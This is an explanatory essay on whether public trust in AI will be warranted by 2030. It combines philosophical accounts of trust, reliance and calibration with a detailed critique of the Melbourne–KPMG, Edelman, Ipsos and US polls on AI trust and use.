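# Public trust in AI, and whether it will be warranted by 2030

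## What it means for trust in AI to be warranted

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human judgement, such as reading medical scans, driving cars, answering questions or writing programs. Most users cannot inspect how it reaches its results, so they must decide whether to accept results they cannot verify, as people often do with doctors and mechanics. Researchers have studied how people make this decision with machines since the 1980s, when early experiments found that users of computer decision aids followed advice that was plainly wrong. The machines have since moved from control rooms to phones, and the question has broadened to whether humans should trust AI by 2030.

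The question of whether people will trust AI in 2030, and whether they should, calls for both a prediction and a judgement. The prediction is about how many people will trust AI, how much, and with what. Polls can answer it, within the limits of what a poll measures. The judgement is about whether AI systems will by then do their work well enough that trusting them is sensible. Polls can't settle this, since trust could double by 2030 because chatbots became more charming, or stay the same while the systems improved a great deal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, "warranted" covers trust that is justified, well-grounded or at least plausible, and the judgement is about warrant in this broad sense.

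### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trusting an AI system means accepting vulnerability to its actions in the belief that it will do what one expects. As a first approximation, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines trust as an attitude, or a mixture of attitudes such as hope and belief, that involves some real exposure to the other party. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this exposure with credit scoring. A loan officer who relies on a computed score may lend to someone who defaults, and an applicant may be wrongly denied a loan. Both can trust the system because both have something to lose. Without that risk, there is no trust to study, which is why Jacovi and Miller dismiss experiments that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

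Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one believes about the system. A clerk who is ordered to follow the software relies on it even if he thinks it useless. In a 1994 laboratory study, Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. The information brought users' confidence closer to the system's real reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take the advice, as Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues report in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023). Because trust and reliance can differ, *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) keeps their measurements separate. Researchers can observe reliance directly, for example by counting how often people change an answer after seeing the machine's recommendation. They mostly have to measure trust with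 questionnaires, whose validity for AI is disputed.

Trustworthiness is a system's actual ability to do a stated task to a stated standard. It does not depend on what users or anyone else thinks.

The standard account of what makes a person or a machine trustworthy comes from a model of trust within organisations that the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995. They named three grounds for trust: ability (skill at the matter in hand), benevolence (goodwill towards the person trusting) and integrity (keeping to principles that person can accept). Only ability carries over easily to software, and when the engineers John Lee and Katrina See adapted the model to automation in 2004, they replaced the three grounds with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it).

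An AI system's purpose comes from its developer. The company that runs a chatbot, for example, may have tuned it to sell subscriptions. Jacovi and Miller therefore leave trust in the developer out of their theory and class it as trust between people, with the machine as an intermediary. This distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply in practice, since a person who reports trusting AI may well be thinking of a company such as Google.

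### Calibrated trust

Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher who has written about trust in medicine and public life, argues that the aim should be well-placed trust, and that simply wanting more trust is a mistake, because trust and trustworthiness vary separately. In a passage from her 2002 book on bioethics, quoted in Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020), she observes that deceivers can attract trust and trustworthy people can fail to get it, so misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust are both common. Raising public trust in AI would therefore do good or harm depending on which systems people came to trust, and for what.

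Engineers reached much the same position by studying accidents. Mehrotra and colleagues trace the idea of calibrating trust to Bonnie Muir's 1987 model of decision aids, and they list cases from those years in which operators erred by ignoring good information as well as by following bad information. Lee and See's 2004 paper gave the usual definition, that trust is calibrated when its level matches the system's trustworthiness. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. For a single output, overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means ignoring it when it is right.

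Trust that matches a system's overall reliability is not enough to make someone a good user. Lee and See also used the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes better performance from worse. A doctor whose diagnostic tool is right 90% of the time might accept 90% of its outputs but choose them at random. In a hundred cases, she would on average follow nine wrong outputs and reject nine right ones. She would do better to accept everything, which would mean following ten wrong outputs but rejecting no right ones. To choose which outputs to reject, she needs to know how likely the tool is to be right in each case.

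After two decades of work, researchers have not agreed on a definition. Mehrotra and colleagues found that the terms "appropriate", "calibrated", "justified" and "warranted" trust are used with overlapping meanings. Some of this overlap is harmless, but confusing calibrated with warranted trust is not, and distinguishing them requires a more exact account.

### What warranted trust responds to

Jacovi and Miller argue that people trust a system to do particular things, rather than trusting it in general. They call each behaviour that the user expects of the system a contract, whether or not anybody wrote it down. Accuracy, keeping data private and treating applicants of different races alike are separate contracts, and evidence that a system keeps one is not evidence that it keeps the others. Jacovi and Miller cite the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who was sure his word processor would handle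 a simple document and equally sure it would crash on a long one. Contracts also hold only within a context. A model that sorts medical samples may do very well on samples like those it learned from but badly on samples with rare features, even though the user is asking for the same thing both times.

Jacovi and Miller conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether users can tell the cases where it is right from the cases where it is wrong. This is the same idea as Lee and See's resolution, though Jacovi and Miller reach it by starting from the model. Suppose a model chooses between two options and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. If it is usually right about one group of cases and usually wrong about another, and an explanation makes this pattern visible, users can follow the model on the first group even though its overall accuracy is still 50%.

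A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if she believes it can and accepts vulnerability to what it does. Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. One can test this by changing how well the system can keep the contract and seeing whether her trust changes too. If it doesn't, her trust is unwarranted, even if relying on the system has gone well so far.

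Their example is a polished interface. A company with a large budget tends to buy both a good model and a good designer, so polished interfaces and accurate predictions often go together, but the polish doesn't make the predictions accurate. Someone who trusts the model because of its interface would keep trusting it if an engineer secretly made the predictions worse. They cite a study of clinical software by Ghassemi and colleagues in which the interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving the doctors' accuracy.

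The definition also suggests an experiment. Researchers can measure people's trust in a system, then make the system worse, improve it or replace it with one that is always right, and measure trust again. The size of the change shows how much of the trust was warranted. Jacovi and Miller knew of little work of this kind, and the results they found were discouraging. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, even data scientists, who had some grasp of the mathematics, came to place unwarranted trust in models.

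The same reasoning applies to distrust, which is more than a lack of trust because it is a belief that the system will fail. Distrusting a system to keep a particular contract is warranted when the system cannot keep it. This distrust is useful because it lets people use an imperfect tool for the things it does well.

Jacovi and Miller describe two ways a model's trustworthiness can lead a user to trust it. Trust is intrinsic when the user understands how the model reasons and finds that this matches her own idea of good reasoning. It is extrinsic when it comes from the model's observed behaviour, much as patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Most of the public can form only extrinsic trust. A layperson who doesn't know what sound reasoning about a mammogram looks like gains nothing from seeing a model's reasoning, however simply it is displayed.

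Extrinsic trust amounts to trust in whoever evaluated the system. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, a set of test cases with known answers, or records of the system in actual use. Relying on test cases or records assumes that they resemble the cases the user will bring, that the world hasn't changed much since they were collected, and that the score measures the contract itself rather than something similar. The last assumption is hard to meet for a contract like fairness, which has several formal measures that no system can satisfy all at once. If any of these assumptions fails, a careful person can follow the published evidence faithfully and still misplace her trust, because the evaluation no longer reflects how the system behaves.

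### Two users of the same assistant

Suppose an AI assistant answers 90% of questions correctly, and two people use it. Ruth has read an independent audit, repeated every month, that puts its accuracy at 90%. Tom hasn't read any audit, but he likes the assistant's fluent, assured tone, which has given him the impression that it is right about nine times in ten. Both have calibrated trust. They would give the same answer in a survey, and if they acted on the same responses from the assistant, they would make the same mistakes.

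Then the company switches to a cheaper model that is just as fluent but right only 60% of the time. Ruth learns of the drop from the next audit, trusts the model less, and starts looking things up. Tom still expects ten errors in every hundred answers, although the new model makes forty.

Only Ruth's trust was warranted, even in the months when her answers and results were no different from Tom's. Jacovi and Miller mention "calibrated" as another name for warranted trust, and Scharowski and colleagues do the same, but Jacovi and Miller's causal test distinguishes calibrated from warranted trust. They accept that a trustworthy model can attract unwarranted trust, and that this trust is then never betrayed. Tom's trust was of this kind until the swap.

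Trust can also be warranted but set at the wrong level. A third user reads every audit but, being a pessimist, subtracts twenty points from the reported accuracy. He expects 70% accuracy when the truth is 90%, and 40% when it is 60%. His trust is warranted because it rises and falls with the system's accuracy, but it is always too low, so he rejects many correct answers.

Ruth's position depends on the audit being current. If the auditors had tested the assistant only once, two years ago, her trust would have survived the swap just as Tom's did. This is a serious problem with software, because a track record supports trust in the version that earned it, and makers revise their software all the time. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes Google Search as an assembly of modules from thousands of researchers and institutions, each open to constant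 revision, so its basic workings can change without any user knowing.

This also means that a poll alone cannot identify warranted trust. A poll records how much people trust AI, and Ruth and Tom trust it equally. One would have to know what their trust is based on, or see whether it changes when a system gets better or worse.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

All this assumes that people can trust AI, which the philosopher Ryan denies. He was criticising the 2019 guidelines of a European Commission expert group, which asked for trust in AI technology itself as well as in the people and organisations behind it. Ryan grants that a person can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it, but he argues that trust between people requires more. Someone who trusts another person can be betrayed, and expects that person to act from a certain motive. On what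 Ryan calls the affective account, the motive is goodwill towards the one who trusts, and on the normative account it is a commitment to do what one ought. An AI system feels nothing, so it cannot be moved by someone's reliance on it. Nor can anyone hold it responsible when it fails.

Ryan argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because it has no motives and they can only act on predictions from its past performance. When a lift breaks down, people are disappointed, but it would be odd to call them betrayed. Ryan takes another example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions, so they can rely on him but have no reason to trust him. The rational account of trust requires only a prediction from past performance, and Ryan holds that it does not describe trust at all.

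Ryan's practical worry, perhaps the stronger part of his case, is that calling a machine trustworthy treats it as responsible for what happens and so excuses its makers. If a driverless car crashes because of a software fault, the manufacturer should not be able to claim that the software made its own decision. Ryan would replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and demand trustworthiness from the organisations behind it.

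Some of the replies are weak. Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher, holds that machines seem to people something like other persons, and that this is enough for a "quasi trust". Ryan calls this misplaced trust, and he seems to be right, since a system can get worse and still seem just as much like a person. Jacovi and Miller say that "reliance" is the wrong word for AI because people attribute intentions to it. People do, but that is a fact about users, and Ryan could cite it in support of his own view. Buechner and Tavani argue that trust can extend across networks of people and programs, such as eBay. Ryan answers that buyers trust the company and only rely on its algorithms, and nothing in the example shows otherwise.

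Nguyen has a better reply, because he rejects the assumption that we can trust only agents. Climbers talk of trusting a rope, and earthquake survivors say they no longer trust the ground. Nguyen thinks they mean it literally. To trust something in this sense is to have an unquestioning attitude toward it, which means being disposed to accept immediately that it will do its job and to deflect questions about whether it will. Trust therefore differs from reliance. A nervous beginner halfway up a cliff relies on the rope as completely as an expert does, but he does not trust it, because he cannot stop thinking about it. After another driver hit Nguyen head-on, he relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their goodwill, but he could no longer stop worrying about them.

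Nguyen can also account for feelings of betrayal. People build some objects so closely into their own functioning that a failure feels like the failure of a limb or of memory. Their reaction is sharper than disappointment but is not a moral accusation. Steering that suddenly fails can provoke this reaction, whereas a collapsed bookshelf is only annoying. Nguyen presents this as one form of trust, alongside trust in goodwill or commitment. *Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) also extends trust to objects and surroundings, drawing on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* to describe a kind of trust that comes before any justified belief. This supports Nguyen's view of what people can trust, but it is less helpful for AI products, where the issue is whether people have reasons for their trust.

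Ryan could answer that Nguyen has described something real but given it the wrong name. Nguyen partly anticipates this and writes that he cares more about the attitude than the word. The dispute over the word may never be resolved, but it matters little here. The definition of trust as accepted vulnerability plus an expectation about performance doesn't mention motives, so Ryan would classify it under his rational account and call it reliance. A reader who agrees with him can replace "trust" with "confident reliance", and Ruth and Tom will differ exactly as before. Ryan's objection does establish that the companies are the place to look for benevolence, integrity and someone to blame. He limited his argument to narrow AI, built for specific or limited tasks, and present-day chatbots do a wider range of things. But the argument depends on feeling and responsibility, and hardly at all on range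 of skill, so it also applies to chatbots unless someone shows that they can feel or bear responsibility.

Nguyen's account raises a different problem. An unquestioning attitude is useful because it resists evidence. People with limited attention cannot examine everything they depend on, and the attitude saves effort, in Nguyen's phrase, "by removing checks". But without checks, people accept errors as easily as truths. Someone who has stopped questioning a system will be slow to notice that it has got worse, and by the causal test her trust loses its warrant to that extent. Nguyen warns against adopting the attitude too readily, though not against adopting it at all, and calls the eager adopter of every new device technologically gullible. He does not explain how to decide which outputs to question.

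### When an output is worth checking

Simple arithmetic goes some way towards one. Let *e* be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, *d* the share of errors that a check would catch, and *c* the cost of the check. A user who never checks loses *e* × *L* per output on average. A user who always checks pays *c* each time and still suffers the errors that slip past, so her average cost is *c* + (1 − *d*) × *e* × *L*. Comparing the two, checking pays when

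*c* < *d* × *e* × *L*

Take a check that catches 80% of errors and a system that errs 2% of the time. If an error costs $500, the check is worth up to 0.8 × 0.02 × $500, or $8. At $60 an hour, that buys eight minutes of somebody's time. If an error costs $50,000, the check is worth up to $800, or more than thirteen hours. The same system with the same error rate can merit a glance in one job and a day and a half of scrutiny in another. The most that such a check is worth, at three error rates, is as follows:

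| Error rate | An error costs $500 | An error costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0.80 | $80 |
| 2% | $8 | $800 |
| 10% | $40 | $4,000 |

Better systems justify fewer checks, and it can be rational to defer to them, which means adopting their judgement without checking it. Whether deference is rational depends as much on the stakes as on the system. If a system starts making a tenth as many errors, but people respond by giving it decisions that matter ten times as much, checking its judgement is just as valuable as before.

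The rule assumes that correcting a caught error costs nothing and that the check never rejects a correct answer. It also uses average losses, but someone who would be ruined by a single error has reason to pay more for a check. The figure for *d* may also be too high. Asking the assistant whether it is sure, or consulting a web page that drew on the same faulty source, may catch very few errors, and if *d* falls to 0.1, the $8 check is worth $1.

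The weakest input is usually *e*, because users seldom know it, so the rule depends on whether their belief about it is warranted. After the swap, Tom still believes that the assistant errs 10% of the time, but it actually errs 40% of the time. If an error costs $500, he would pay at most $40 for a check that is worth $160, so he wrongly turns down a $100 check, while Ruth, who has the new audit, buys it.

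The rule also treats each check only as a way to catch one error, but each check also gives a little evidence about the error rate. A person who applied the rule strictly to low-stakes outputs would never check any of them, and so would never find out that the system had deteriorated. Someone has to keep testing a sample of these outputs, even though they aren't worth checking individually. Users can do this themselves, but most will have to rely on an auditor or a regulator. If nobody does it, even a person who started with good evidence ends up in Tom's position.

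## The Melbourne–KPMG survey of trust in 47 countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of survey respondents were willing to trust AI systems, although 66% were already using AI tools. The survey covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey, who study trust at the University of Melbourne, led the survey, the fourth in a series that began in Australia in 2020. The university's page for the study had no announcement of a newer wave by June 2026, so these figures are the latest in the series, but they don't reflect developments in AI since January 2025.

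### From a panel to a percentage

The respondents came from online panels, which are lists of people who have signed up to answer surveys, run by the market research company Dynata. Each country had between 1,001 and 1,098 respondents. The researchers tried to match each national sample to official statistics on age, gender and region to within five percentage points, but missed this target in some countries. People over 65 made up 11% of the Slovenian sample instead of 27%, and only a third of the respondents in the United Arab Emirates were women. Professional translators put the English questions into each country's main languages, and different translators translated them back to check for changes in meaning. The researchers excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave the same answer to every question.

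Each respondent then read a short description of one kind of AI, picked at random by a computer: generative AI (systems that write text or make images on request), AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote staff, or AI systems in general. The seven trust questions were all about that kind of AI. They began "How willing are you to…" and ended with phrases such as "Rely on information or content provided by an AI system", "Share relevant information about yourself" with it, or simply "Trust AI systems". These questions fit the definition of trust as accepted vulnerability better than most polls do, because respondents say what they would expose themselves to.

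Respondents answered on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", with "neither willing nor unwilling" in the middle. Gillespie and colleagues counted the top three points as willing to trust, which gave 46%. The middle point accounted for 19% and the bottom three for 35%. Someone who is "somewhat willing" to trust AI therefore counts as much as someone who is completely willing. How the middle answer is counted matters even more, because the press release, Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), described more than half of people as unwilling to trust AI, which is true only if most of those who chose the middle answer count as unwilling. The report itself uses the milder word "wary" for the same 54%.

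The 46% is also an average of countries rather than of people. In the survey's 30 advanced economies, 39% were willing to trust AI, and in its 17 emerging economies, 57% were. Weighting every country equally gives (30 × 39 + 17 × 57) / 47 = 45.5%. Estonia therefore counts as much as India, which has about a thousand times its population. A figure for humanity would have to weight countries by population, and would be higher if the Indian and Chinese samples could be taken at face value.

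KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, helped to fund the survey. The money came from KPMG Australia, KPMG International and the university, partly through a "Chair in Trust" research partnership between the university and the Australian firm. The university says the research team worked independently and led the design, data collection, analysis and reporting, with advice from a board that included people from industry. Several board members work for KPMG, including its global head of AI. There is little reason to suspect the headline figure, which is unfavourable to AI. There is more reason for caution about the finding that four in five people would be more willing to trust AI if organisations adopted assurance mechanisms such as independent third-party checks, because firms like KPMG sell such checks and the question was hypothetical.

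### What people answered

The International Monetary Fund's division of countries into advanced and emerging economies turned out to organise most of the results.

| Share of respondents who | Advanced | Emerging | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| use AI tools at least every few months | 58% | 80% | 66% |
| are willing to trust AI systems | 39% | 57% | 46% |
| consider AI systems trustworthy | 52% | 69% | 58% |
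| accept the use of AI at least moderately | 65% | 84% | 72% |
| feel at least moderately optimistic about AI | 61% | 82% | 68% |
| feel at least moderately worried about AI | 64% | 56% | 61% |

The 66% who use AI "regularly" include people who use it only every few months. Only 38% use it weekly or daily. Even so, many people evidently use AI systems they are not willing to trust, which can make sense if, for example, they ask a chatbot for a draft and then check it. People who are more willing to trust AI tend to use it more often, but the correlation is moderate (0.48, where 1 would be perfect).

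More people consider AI trustworthy (58%) than are willing to trust it (46%), presumably because relying on a system is riskier than calling it accurate. Respondents were also more likely to think that AI systems give accurate and helpful output (65%) than that they are safe, secure and ethically sound (52%).

Respondents were more willing to trust healthcare AI (52%) than AI in general (45%), generative AI (44%) or AI in hiring (42%). Because a computer assigned the topics at random, this difference comes from the application rather than from who answered. Experience can explain little of it, since only 18% of those asked about healthcare AI had any experience of it, compared with 50% for generative AI. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people extend their confidence in doctors to the software. That may be reasonable if doctors choose their tools carefully, but then the trust depends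 on the doctors' judgement and would not fall if a hospital unknowingly bought a bad tool.

### Less trust than in 2022

The team had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Across these countries, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43% in two years, and the share who considered them trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. The share who were worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%. Willingness to rely on AI dropped in 12 of the 17 countries, most of all in Japan (from 43% to 21%) and Brazil (from 67% to 53%).

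The comparison is fairly careful. It leaves out generative AI, which the researchers first asked about in 2024, and uses only questions that stayed the same or nearly the same. But each wave used a new sample, so the comparison cannot show that any individual changed their mind, and two points in time are weak evidence of a trend.

Gillespie and colleagues think people learned AI's limits by using it, and so became more thoughtful about relying on it. Their own country figures only partly support this. If exposure lowered trust, trust should have fallen most where use grew most. Japan had the steepest fall, but the share of employees using AI at work there barely changed, from 49% to 51%. In the United States that share rose from 37% to 66%, yet the average score for willingness to rely on AI fell less than half as much as in Japan. Finland fits the theory better, as neither use at work nor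 willingness to rely on AI changed much there. But use at work is only part of people's exposure to AI, and much of what they know about it comes from the news.

Even if the theory is right, the lower figure is not necessarily better calibrated. People may have corrected an earlier excess of trust. But AI systems became more capable over those two years, so people may instead have lost trust in systems that had come to deserve more of it. The survey did not measure how trustworthy the systems were, so it cannot show which happened.

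### Edelman and Ipsos

Other international surveys produce different results, often because their questions differ. The public relations firm Edelman has surveyed trust in institutions annually for 26 years. Its *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026) reports on an online survey of 33,938 people in 28 countries in October and November 2025, with samples again matched on age, gender and region. It uses a nine-point scale and counts the top four points as trust. This threshold is about as lenient as the Melbourne survey's, since random answers would count as trust 44% of the time on the nine-point scale and 43% of the time on Melbourne's seven-point one. The surveys differ more in what people rate, since Edelman's main questions are about institutions and companies rather than a respondent's own willingness to rely on a machine.

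Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) polled people specifically about AI, with about 1,000 respondents in each of Brazil, China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Richard Edelman (2025), who heads the firm, wrote in *Fortune* of a deep unease about jobs and of consumers who do not understand what AI will do for them. An average over these five countries would be a poor measure of trust worldwide, because a fifth of it would come from China, one of the countries where the Melbourne team found the most trust.

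The polling company Ipsos asks people whether they agree with statements about "products and services" that use AI. In 2025, 52% of people across 30 countries said they were excited about these and 53% said they were nervous, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025). A year later the two figures were still almost level, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that the same people often feel both. Nervousness then averaged 50% across 32 countries, so the change from 53% may come from the different set of countries surveyed. National figures can be far from these averages. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, for example, 62% of Britons were nervous and 29% were excited.

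Answer options can shift a survey result as much as a real difference of opinion can. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium of AI statistics, cites a 2025 Ipsos survey in which 59% of respondents thought that the benefits of AI products outweigh the drawbacks. In the Melbourne survey, only 42% thought that the benefits outweigh the risks. But Melbourne respondents could also answer that the two balance, and 26% did, while the other 32% thought the risks were greater. If that 26% had split in the same proportion as everyone else, the share favouring the benefits would have been 42 / (42 + 32), or 57%. The near match is partly luck, because the surveys also differ in countries and dates, but it shows that the answer options alone could explain the 17-point gap.

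The choice of countries has a similar effect. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are among the most optimistic countries in the Ipsos data, and the Melbourne survey included none of them. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, found more people concerned than excited. Pew asks people which feeling is stronger, while Ipsos lets them report both, and many people feel both. Where the surveys' questions are most alike, the results roughly agree. In the Melbourne survey, 34% of New Zealanders were willing to trust AI. In 2026, Ipsos found that 40% of New Zealanders trusted AI to be free from bias and 39% trusted that companies using AI would protect their data.

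### Why emerging economies report more trust

All of these surveys find large differences between countries. In the Melbourne data, trust in AI is 18 points higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones, and national figures range from 79% in Nigeria to 25% in Finland. The link with wealth is strong but has exceptions, since Norwegians are more willing to trust AI than Poles are. It may also be partly an artefact of who answers online surveys.

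In poorer countries, people on online panels tend to be younger, richer, more urban and better educated than the general population. University graduates made up 87% of the Indian sample and 78% of the Nigerian one. Across all countries, graduates were more willing to trust AI than non-graduates (52% against 39%), so an excess of graduates inflates the result. Graduates averaged 59% of the samples in emerging economies. If their true share were 20%, correcting for this would lower the trust figure for those economies by roughly five points (0.39 × 13), from 57% to 52%. That would still leave a gap of 13 points with advanced economies.

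Gillespie and colleagues compared the two groups of countries more formally, holding age and education constant, and the differences remained. This is good evidence that age and education do not explain the gap on their own, but the makeup of the panels could still account for some of it. The comparison did not control for income, which is much more strongly associated with trust than education is. Among people who placed themselves in the high income groups, 69% were willing to trust AI, compared with 32% in the low income groups. Adjustment also cannot recover the views of people who were never asked. Only about 80 of the thousand or so Indian respondents had no education beyond school, and all 80 had joined an online panel, so they are unlikely to represent the several hundred million other Indians with no more than a school education.

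Response habits could also explain the higher trust reported in emerging economies. In some cultures people agree more readily with survey statements or use the top of a scale more freely, and since "willing" is always the favourable answer, this would look like trust. The survey offers some evidence against this explanation, because people who simply favoured high numbers would report more worry as well as more optimism, yet respondents in emerging economies reported less worry than those in advanced ones. One result suggesting that people in emerging economies know more about AI is weaker than it looks. They did better when asked whether social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI, but the right answer was "yes" all three times, so anyone inclined to say yes would have scored full marks.

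Trust in institutions appears to have the best statistical support as an explanation for trust in AI. Gillespie and colleagues fitted a structural equation model, which estimates how well several sets of answers jointly predict another. The best predictor of trust in AI was a combination of believing that current laws make AI safe and having confidence in governments, companies and other bodies to use it in the public interest. A rise of one standard deviation in this combination was associated with a rise of 0.62 in trust. The figure for expected benefits was 0.23, for knowledge of AI 0.11, and for concern about risks −0.08. Confidence in technology companies was also higher in emerging economies, where 84% of people had at least moderate confidence, compared with 64% in advanced ones.

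But being confident that companies will use AI well is very close to trusting AI, so it is not surprising that one predicts the other. The researchers also warn that answers collected at one moment cannot establish causes. And a factor that predicts differences between individuals may not explain differences between countries. For example, the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) found that optimism about government use of AI was more closely related to trust in public institutions across individuals than across countries.

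Edelman's figures allow a small test with a question that doesn't mention AI. They show how many people in eight countries trust companies based at home and how many trust companies based abroad.

| Country | Trust in AI, average out of 7 (Melbourne) | Trust companies from home (Edelman) | Trust companies from abroad (Edelman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.0 | 90% | 73% |
| Brazil | 4.4 | 60% | 53% |
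| Mexico | 4.2 | 66% | 55% |
| United Kingdom | 3.9 | 68% | 43% |
| United States | 3.8 | 60% | 44% |
| Canada | 3.6 | 75% | 44% |
| Germany | 3.5 | 63% | 34% |
| Japan | 3.5 | 58% | 29% |

Trust in domestic companies does not predict trust in AI well. Brazilians trust domestic companies no more than Americans do and considerably less than Canadians do, but they trust AI much more than either. This counts against the idea that people in emerging economies have more faith in business, and against the idea that they tend to give favourable answers, since that should have raised Brazilians' reported trust in domestic companies too. Trust in foreign companies matches trust in AI much more closely. This makes some sense because the best-known AI companies are foreign to most of these countries, but that reason does not apply to Americans, and eight countries are too few to support a firm conclusion.

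The Melbourne team favours another explanation, that AI benefits people in emerging economies more. In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) suggest that it offers them relatively more opportunity, and the full report gives the example of medical AI in places with few doctors. Among people with experience of the kind of AI they were asked about, 82% in emerging economies had seen or felt benefits from it, compared with 65% in advanced ones. Ipsos likewise found that people tend to be more excited about AI in countries with a better economic outlook. This evidence fits the explanation, but people who already trust AI are more likely to use it and to credit it with good results, so trust could also lead people to report benefits. The medical example is hard to reconcile with the survey's finding that only 28% of respondents in emerging economies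 had encountered AI in healthcare.

The panels probably explain some of the gap, and possibly more than the researchers' check suggests. Respondents' habit of agreeing seems to be a minor factor. Confidence in institutions and experience of AI's benefits are both correlated with trust, but nobody has shown that either causes the difference between countries.

### What trust questionnaires measure

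All of this assumes that the questions measure trust. Researchers mostly borrow questionnaires written about other machines. Scharowski and colleagues tested the most popular one, a list of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Seven of the statements express trust and five express suspicion. Researchers often reverse the suspicion scores and average all 12, treating distrust as simply low trust.

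In the test, 1,485 Americans each watched two videos, one of a driverless car and one of a chatbot. One of the two systems worked properly and the other failed badly. The failing car appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the failing chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Scharowski and colleagues found that a single underlying attitude could not explain the pattern of answers. The single-attitude model scored 0.157 on a standard measure of misfit, where the target was below 0.06. A model with separate attitudes of trust and distrust scored 0.103, which also missed that target, but it met two others that the single-attitude model missed. People who scored high on trust usually scored low on distrust (a correlation of −0.70), but some scored high on both or low on both.

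The Melbourne survey used a different questionnaire, so the result doesn't directly apply to it. The researchers report that its questions give consistent answers and that they validated it in earlier surveys. But it uses a single scale from unwilling to willing. If distrust is a separate attitude from trust, the 35% at the unwilling end may include both people who believe AI will fail them and people who have no use for it, and the 19% in the middle may include both people who are indifferent and people who are torn.

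The videos also gave encouraging evidence that trust can respond to quality. Whether the system worked or failed accounted for 45% of the variation in trust scores, a very large effect. This resembles the experiment that Jacovi and Miller's definition of warranted trust calls for, in which researchers change the system and see whether trust changes with it. But anyone can see that a chatbot is wrong about 50 and 5,000, and trust may not fall at all after an error that few people would notice, such as the wrong dose of a medicine.

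We learn even less from a survey, because it doesn't ask everyone about the same system. A respondent in Lagos and one in Helsinki who are asked about "AI systems" may be thinking of different products and tasks. If they had the same chatbot and task in mind, 79% and 25% could not both be the right level of trust, but otherwise both might be, since a chatbot may work better in one language than in another. The score doesn't record people's reasons either, so Ruth and Tom would both tick "willing".

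The survey's questions about behaviour at work bear more directly on whether trust in AI is warranted. Two in three employees who use AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Some of the unchecked output was no doubt too trivial to check, but the mistakes show that many employees had followed AI when it was wrong.

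## American polls on AI use and trust, 2021 to 2026

Several American pollsters have repeatedly asked new samples the same questions about AI, so their polls are a better guide to trends than the Melbourne survey's two rounds. Americans now use AI much more than they did and worry more about its effects. Their trust in the information it gives them hardly changed between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

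### More use and the same trust

The clearest comparison comes from two telephone polls by Quinnipiac University. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers 1,562 adults interviewed in April 2025, and *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,397 interviewed in March 2026. Interviewers asked how much of the time people think they "can trust the information generated by AI". The share answering "most of the time" or "almost all of the time" was 22% in 2025 and 21% in 2026. In both years, about half chose "only some of the time" and about a quarter chose "hardly ever".

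Over the same 11 months, the share who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%. The share who had used it to analyze data rose from 17% to 27%, and the share who had used it to create images rose from 16% to 24%.

The surveys behind these increases were not quite comparable. In 2025 the interviewers first asked how often people used tools such as ChatGPT, and did not read the list of activities to the 33% who said "never". In 2026 everybody heard the list, which may have reminded some people of uses they had forgotten. But other pollsters also found use rising. Tynes, in *Pew: Young Americans grow more wary of AI*, cites a Pew Research Center finding that about half of adults use chatbots, up from roughly a third two years earlier. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) reports that 56% said in October 2026 that they used AI every week,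 up seven points from December.

Two computer scientists at Quinnipiac interpreted almost the same trust figure in opposite ways. In 2025 Brian O'Neill called it reassuring, a sign of healthy scepticism. In 2026 Chetan Jaiswal called the contrast between use and trust a striking contradiction. The polls can't show which interpretation is right, because nobody measured how accurate the respondents' chatbots were. Someone like Ruth, whose assistant is right nine times in ten, should answer "most of the time" if she takes the question literally. But if she takes "can trust" to mean "can use without checking", "only some of the time" is a sensible answer about the same assistant.

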